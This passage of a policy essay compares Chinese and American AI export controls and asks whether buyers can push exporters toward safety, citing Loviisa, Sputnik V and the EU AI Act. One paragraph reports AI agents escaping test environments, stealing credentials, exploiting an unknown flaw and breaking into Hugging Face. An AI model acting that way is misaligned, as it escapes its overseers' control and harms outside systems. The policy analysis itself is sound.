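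For now, the rule would have little effect on the leading developers. Most of the largest Chinese models are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is an exception, but Baidu, which has kept its weights private, could still sell hosted access to it. The rule would affect Baidu more if, for example, it wanted to install the model in a foreign bank's data centre. The effect could also increase as models grow, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

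#### Registration and the Manus case

Part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the ministries adopt the final catalogue, a firm must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports that a firm had started but not finished by 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement. Officials will be able to see from the registrations what firms are sending abroad before deciding what to restrict.

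Firms have to register when they transfer ownership of a technology, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control. The last condition closes the route that Manus took. Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its head office and main staff to Singapore in summer 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the news, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

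The government had to stop that sale through its review of foreign investment. Under the draft, a similar company would also need an export licence for any restricted technology it had developed in China, even if it had moved to Singapore first.

Registration has not stopped developers from publishing models so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then published technology or licensed it abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster. The broadcaster wanted to reassure foreign customers, so it may have chosen the easiest cases.

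Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final list by early December. The law firm Yulchon wrote on 1 December that the ministries had yet to settle the list's scope (*China Moves To Expand Export Controls*, 2026). Two days later, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the plan as a proposal (*China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026).

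### Does China want to prevent misuse or keep its know-how?

The commerce ministry mainly argues that criminals or other hostile groups could use these technologies to attack important computer systems. It also says it wants to keep AI under human control. Parts of the list support this. The list bans exports of software that writes malicious code that evades detection, which makes sense for any government worried about hackers. The biomedical part of the draft also bans exports of techniques for making germs more dangerous.

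Most of the AI list has little to do with hackers, though. It includes software that coordinates 10,000 AI chips and a cheaper way to train a frontier model, which a foreign competitor would want but a criminal gang has no use for.

The top-ten test also suggests a competitive motive. A model that falls from tenth to eleventh place is as dangerous as before, but it no longer gives China the same lead. The ministry said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, whereas a government worried mainly about misuse would remove them once defences against them had improved. Viner's mercantilists similarly cared about relative wealth.

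The draft's treatment of open weights is the hardest part to reconcile with the ministry's argument. British and American testers found in July that Kimi K3 can sometimes carry out an attack on a poorly defended company network, but the draft would not restrict it because its weights are already public. New open-weight releases would get automatic licences, even though anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Private weights would need an ordinary licence, even though the developer would know the customer's name.

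Leaving hosted access unrestricted is easier to defend on safety grounds, because the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. But the draft does not require providers to do either. If its main aim were to prevent misuse, we would expect it to.

China more likely wants to sell the use of its models while keeping the means of making them. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, said the catalogue should prevent the outflow of core technologies. Its solar controls similarly cover production methods and key equipment in an industry that China dominates. Publishing model weights is consistent with this aim, because weights show how a model is built but don't include the training data or the code and methods that produced it.

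Besides protecting know-how, China is restricting exports that could help a foreign army. From 29 December, it will require licences for some finished robots, including four-legged machines that are unusually fast or can work in extreme temperatures. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* reports that officials cited military uses such as reconnaissance. Chinese leaders may not separate the two motives, since Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

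The draft also shows firms' influence. Lawyers who took part say officials began consulting research institutes, industry groups and leading companies in the first half of 2026 and changed some of the AI entries as a result. Firms would probably have asked for free hosted access and easy open-weight releases, and they got both. The market account therefore explains the exceptions at least as well as the mercantilist account does.

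The draft does not yet stop firms from giving away their best models, but it would make stopping them easier, because officials could end automatic licences without a new law.

### What each country sells and withholds

| | United States | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Free, except for two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Free |
| Private weights of large models | No general licence rule in force | Licence above the thresholds |
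| Open weights | Free | Free once public; automatic licence for new releases |
| AI chips | H200 sold to approved Chinese buyers with a 25 per cent tariff; newer chips withheld | Finished chips free; licence for advanced designs |

The United States sees its main advantage in chips, and China sees its own in methods and designs. Each withholds some of what the other most needs to catch up. But American policy has been inconsistent about who the rival is. In June 2026, a Canadian programmer could not use Fable, while an approved Chinese company could buy H200 chips if the Chinese government allowed it.

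The government may have needed to act against Fable quickly and broadly, because a hacker could use a model to do damage within hours, whereas chips add to a country's strength over years. But this does not explain why the order still covered close allies after the first few days, when officials had time to write exceptions. The Biden rule was at least an attempt to rank countries by how much the United States trusted them.

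#### Who could object?

Lutnick's order reached Anthropic as a private letter, with no warning to its customers and no chance for the public to comment. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but Kessler said that such letters do not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the bureau increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, and Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security.

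China published its draft with numerical thresholds and gave the public a month to comment, so in this case its procedure was more open than the American one. But officials blocked the sale of Manus before writing the rule that would cover such sales. They also kept the power to add reasons for registration later. A Chinese company that disagrees with a licensing decision can lobby the ministry, but it is unlikely to sue, as Legion did, or to find a legislator to question the minister in public.

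Foreign users had no formal say in the American decision and would have none over individual licences under the Chinese draft. They can still choose another supplier, and some began to look at open-weight models after losing access to Fable.

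## Can foreign buyers make exporters safer and more open?

Buyers who can switch suppliers have some power over what exporters sell them. A large country with strict rules can use that power to make a product safer, sometimes for buyers everywhere. But exporters often make a separate version for that country, and most governments have neither a large enough market nor the expertise to demand one.

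### Trading up

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that open trade often strengthens safety and environmental rules. He called this the California effect. Firms that want to sell in California must meet its strict rules, and many find it cheaper to make all their products to that standard than to make two versions.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A later version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions for a country's rules to spread through trade alone:

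- Its market is large compared with the exporter's other markets.
- Its officials have the expertise to enforce the rules and the power to exclude firms that break them.
- It wants stricter rules than other countries do.
- It regulates something that cannot move away, such as sales to its consumers.
- Exporters cannot cheaply keep different standards for different countries.

Whether people elsewhere benefit depends on the last condition. Suppose a firm sells 30 units in a strict market and 70 elsewhere, and the strict standard adds $1 million to the cost of each unit. Making all 100 units to that standard costs an extra $100 million, while making two versions costs an extra $30 million plus the cost of a second production line. The firm will therefore make two versions if the second line costs less than $70 million, and sell the safer version everywhere if it costs more.

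Bradford uses chemicals as an example of a single standard. Dow Chemical made all its products comply with EU rules, wherever it sold them. Carmakers instead fit different emissions technology for different regions. American carmakers largely ignored an EU rule on recyclable parts because they sold almost no cars in the EU, while Japanese and Korean carmakers adjusted to it.

Firms that have already paid to meet a foreign standard may ask their own government to impose it on domestic competitors. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This is only a correlation, and a government that wants cleaner air might both set strict standards and encourage its carmakers to export to strict markets. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, which introduces ten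 essays on the subject, reports some movement towards stricter rules but also lasting differences between countries.

### A safer reactor for Finland

The Soviet Union changed a reactor to meet Finland's demands. In July 1969 Finland ordered a 440-megawatt nuclear plant for Loviisa, modelled on a Soviet plant at Novovoronezh. The Finnish negotiators wanted a gas-tight containment, which similar Soviet reactors lacked. This strong shell would hold in radioactive material if the reactor failed.

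Jåfs (2009), in *Introduktionen av kärnkraften i Finland*, describes the containment as a particular sticking point in the Moscow talks. Anastas Petrosyants, who headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, said that calculations and experience at Novovoronezh had proved a catastrophic accident impossible. Three Finns insisted on the Western approach of designing for the worst credible accident: Erkki Laurila, a leading physicist; Antti Vuorinen of the radiation safety authority; and Kalevi Numminen of Imatran Voima, the state-owned utility buying the plant.

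The Finns got their containment, but much of the extra safety equipment was not Soviet. Fortum, which now owns the plant, says in its *History* that manufacturers built the steel containment under licence from the American company Westinghouse and that the safety and control systems were Western. Sjoblom and Toivola add in *Operations experience in Finland* that the plant was much more automated than the Soviet plants it was modelled on. The Soviet steam generators made the containment unusually wide, and some components would not have survived an accident inside an ordinary containment. Redesigning them would have taken too long, so the engineers added ice to condense the steam.

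Imatran Voima paid for the plant, which cost an estimated 450 million marks. In 1968 the Soviet Union had offered credit for its share at 2.5 per cent interest over 20 years. It is unclear how much the containment added to the price or whether the Soviet supplier covered any of the increase.

By 1969 Finland was negotiating only with Moscow, partly for political reasons, but its bargaining position was still better than its size suggests. It had engineers who knew what to ask for, and it had shown that it could wait. Swedish and British suppliers had competed for the order, and in July 1968 the government had rejected every bid and told Imatran Voima to meet demand until 1975 with conventional power.

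It was easier for the buyer to improve what surrounded the reactor than the reactor itself. The Soviet Union made its pressure vessels narrow enough to travel by rail, which exposed the steel to more radiation and made it brittle sooner. Finnish operators later had to replace the outermost fuel with dummy elements to slow the damage.

Other customers did not automatically get the safer version built at Loviisa in Finland. Bulgaria and East Germany received 440-megawatt reactors without a full containment in the 1970s. The Soviet Union did include one in its 1,000-megawatt design, but the Finnish order may have had little to do with that. Loviisa therefore shows that a competent buyer can protect itself, but it is much weaker evidence that such a buyer raises the exporter's standards elsewhere.

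### Sputnik V and the demand for data

Russia's sovereign wealth fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, sold the Covid-19 vaccine Sputnik V abroad. By late April 2021, 62 countries, most of them in the developing world, had approved it, according to *Brazil Rejects Russian Covid-19 Vaccine* (Pearson and Lewis, 2021). Their combined population was more than three billion.

Brazil's drug regulator, Anvisa, was also under great pressure to approve Sputnik V. DW's *Brazil regulator rejects Russia's Sputnik vaccine* (2021) put the country's COVID-19 death toll at nearly 400,000. Campos (2021), the Anvisa director who presented the case, listed import requests from ten states. On 26 April, the agency's five directors unanimously refused the requests. Vilela (2021), in *Brazil drug regulator rejects import and use of Sputnik V*, reports that they found the manufacturer's documents flawed and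 incomplete.

Anvisa's most serious concern was the adenovirus that carries the vaccine into human cells. It should be unable to multiply, but the agency concluded that some batches contained virus that could. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Brazil regulator rejects Sputnik vaccine Russia cries foul* (2021), the fund denied this, called the decision political and pointed to a report in which the American government took credit for persuading Brazil not to buy the vaccine. The Moscow Times (2021) reported Anvisa's reply that the finding came from documents the developer had submitted. The two sides also disagreed about whether Brazilian inspectors had been allowed into the factories.

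Sputnik V's producers said they had given Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, more information than any agency that had approved the vaccine, according to The Brazilian Report. Their complaint suggests that a determined regulator can get an exporter to disclose more. It also suggests that dozens of governments approved the vaccine with less evidence than the amount Brazil considered inadequate. Brazil later allowed imports with numerous conditions, according to Pink Sheet's *Brazil Regulator Rejects Sputnik V Vaccine Citing Serious Quality & Safety Concerns*.

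The European Medicines Agency began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021 and never approved it. Hungary used the vaccine anyway under its own emergency approval. Slovakia bought 200,000 doses, and its drug agency then said the producer had supplied too little data to weigh the benefits against the risks. The EU was a rich market with a capable regulator, but Bradford's theory predicts little change in the exporter's behavior here because the Russian fund had plenty of other customers, including some inside the EU.

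### Which demands would improve an AI model for everyone?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined whether developers outside Europe would voluntarily follow the EU's planned AI rules, and whether other governments would copy them. Much depends on what a rule requires, since developers can confine some changes to one country.

| Demand | Can the developer limit it to one country? |
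|---|---|
| Test a model before its first release | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Remove a dangerous ability through training | Only by maintaining a second model |
| Contain experimental models securely | No |
| Add filters, warnings or privacy settings | Yes |
| Report risks confidentially to a regulator | Yes |
| Publish a risk report | No, because anyone can read it |

Training a second frontier model is extremely expensive, so rules about training and testing should spread most readily to other markets. Exporters can more easily limit filters and confidential reports to the countries that require them, as carmakers can with emissions equipment.

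#### The EU's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the first half of 2026, 3 per cent of its annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion, though losing the European market could cost a developer far more.

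Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in the OpenAI case, from July, several models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained passwords or similar credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

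An EU order to contain such models better would be a promising case for the Brussels effect, because OpenAI could hardly contain them for Europeans alone. But the law may not allow such an order. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

The EU's influence on models already on sale is hard to detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its voluntary code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Several of these companies had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires such frameworks from large developers. Average transparency scores fell in 2025, the year the EU's first disclosure duties for these models took effect. No developer appears to have retrained a frontier model because of the AI Act.

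Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not let people or companies based in the EU use the models to process images. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision.

#### Bans on apps

Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, after the company said European law did not apply to it. Taiwan and Australia soon banned the app from government devices.

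South Korea got a clearer result. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the urging of the data protection regulator, which found that the company had sent prompts to a Chinese firm without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and downloads resumed in April. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate inquiry after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false.

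These changes concerned data and warnings, and did not make the model safer. Banning an app also doesn't stop people from using the model's weights. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, American companies were running it on their own computers, which avoided sending data to China. One of them, Perplexity, retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors restrict.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how a company can combine a single standard with separate versions. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. The company then stopped Grok's account on the social network X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes, for users everywhere. It blocked other ways of making such images only in countries where they were illegal. British and Californian authorities were also investigating, so the two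 bans deserve only part of the credit.

### Buyers with few suppliers

Few countries have a market like the EU's or regulators as experienced as South Korea's. Woodward and Rogoyski call countries without a frontier developer "dependent states", and cite an index in which American and Chinese developers made all 50 top-ranked models. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

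In such a market, the seller can set conditions for the buyer. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China to get chips. A country in that position is unlikely to risk its supply by demanding more safety tests, especially when Washington may favour buyers with light regulation.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, and China built BeiDou. Most countries cannot afford to build their own frontier AI.

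Foreign buyers can still afford a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski advise important organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model ready on domestic computers. They estimate that the computers for essential public services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest models need a lot of hardware. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

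### Have buyers moved to Chinese open models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Only the second percentage leaves out less popular models, so the real increase was probably smaller than the difference between the two.

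OpenRouter's users are also a poor sample of the world's buyers. Many are programmers who switch models easily and care about price, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. OpenRouter ranks models by how much text they process, so a cheap model with huge volumes can lead the ranking and earn very little.

A survey of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator offers some support. Nearly half of those that replied ran most of their working products on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or through American hosts. Woodward and Rogoyski take these findings from a letter lobbying for open models, and the figure covers models from every country.

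Graylin and Rosenwasser link the shift to the June 2026 shutdown, noting that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the next day and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published one, built on Alibaba's Qwen, a day later. Both projects must have begun before the shutdown, since nobody develops a model in two days. The OpenRouter figures appeared less than three weeks after the shutdown, so most of the growth since 2024 must have other causes, most likely low prices and the freedom to adapt the models. The shutdown gave buyers another reason to stay with models they were already choosing.

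Chinese open models only partly protect buyers from being cut off. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing's October proposal for export controls signaled that it could stop the supply. Shivam (2026) cites an analyst in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* who thinks the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. Buyers might then wait longer for the next model.

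The United States could interfere as well. In July 2026, after reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and firms protested, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta issued a joint statement defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side in Washington that week.

### Availability against safety

A buyer that fears losing access may sensibly choose a less safe model, because it bears the whole cost of an interruption but only part of the cost of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden shutdown would cost a company $20 million and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $2 million. Switching to an open model avoids that loss, but adds $1 million a year in expected accident costs for the company and $3 million for other people. Switching therefore saves the company $1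 million a year but leaves society as a whole, including the company, $2 million worse off.

The company would do better still if it could instead keep an open model in reserve for $500,000 a year. It would then use the hosted model, with the provider's monitoring, except during a shutdown. This is a strong argument for Woodward and Rogoyski's advice, provided the hosted model is safer. But a company that uses an open model for harmless work behind good security may add very little risk.

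A reserve also makes it easier to demand safety from the main supplier, because a government with no alternative would harm itself by refusing the supplier's product. Finland could reject every reactor bid in 1968 because it could build conventional power stations in the meantime. A government that can run an adequate model on its own computers can refuse a hosted one, as Anvisa refused Sputnik V, until the developer supplies its test results.

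Governments also need people who can understand those results. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the necessary skills would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which is more than the United States gives its own testing centre. Poorer countries could share a laboratory or rely on work that others publish. For example, any government can read the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 before using the model in a hospital or tax office, though it would still have to add its own safeguards.
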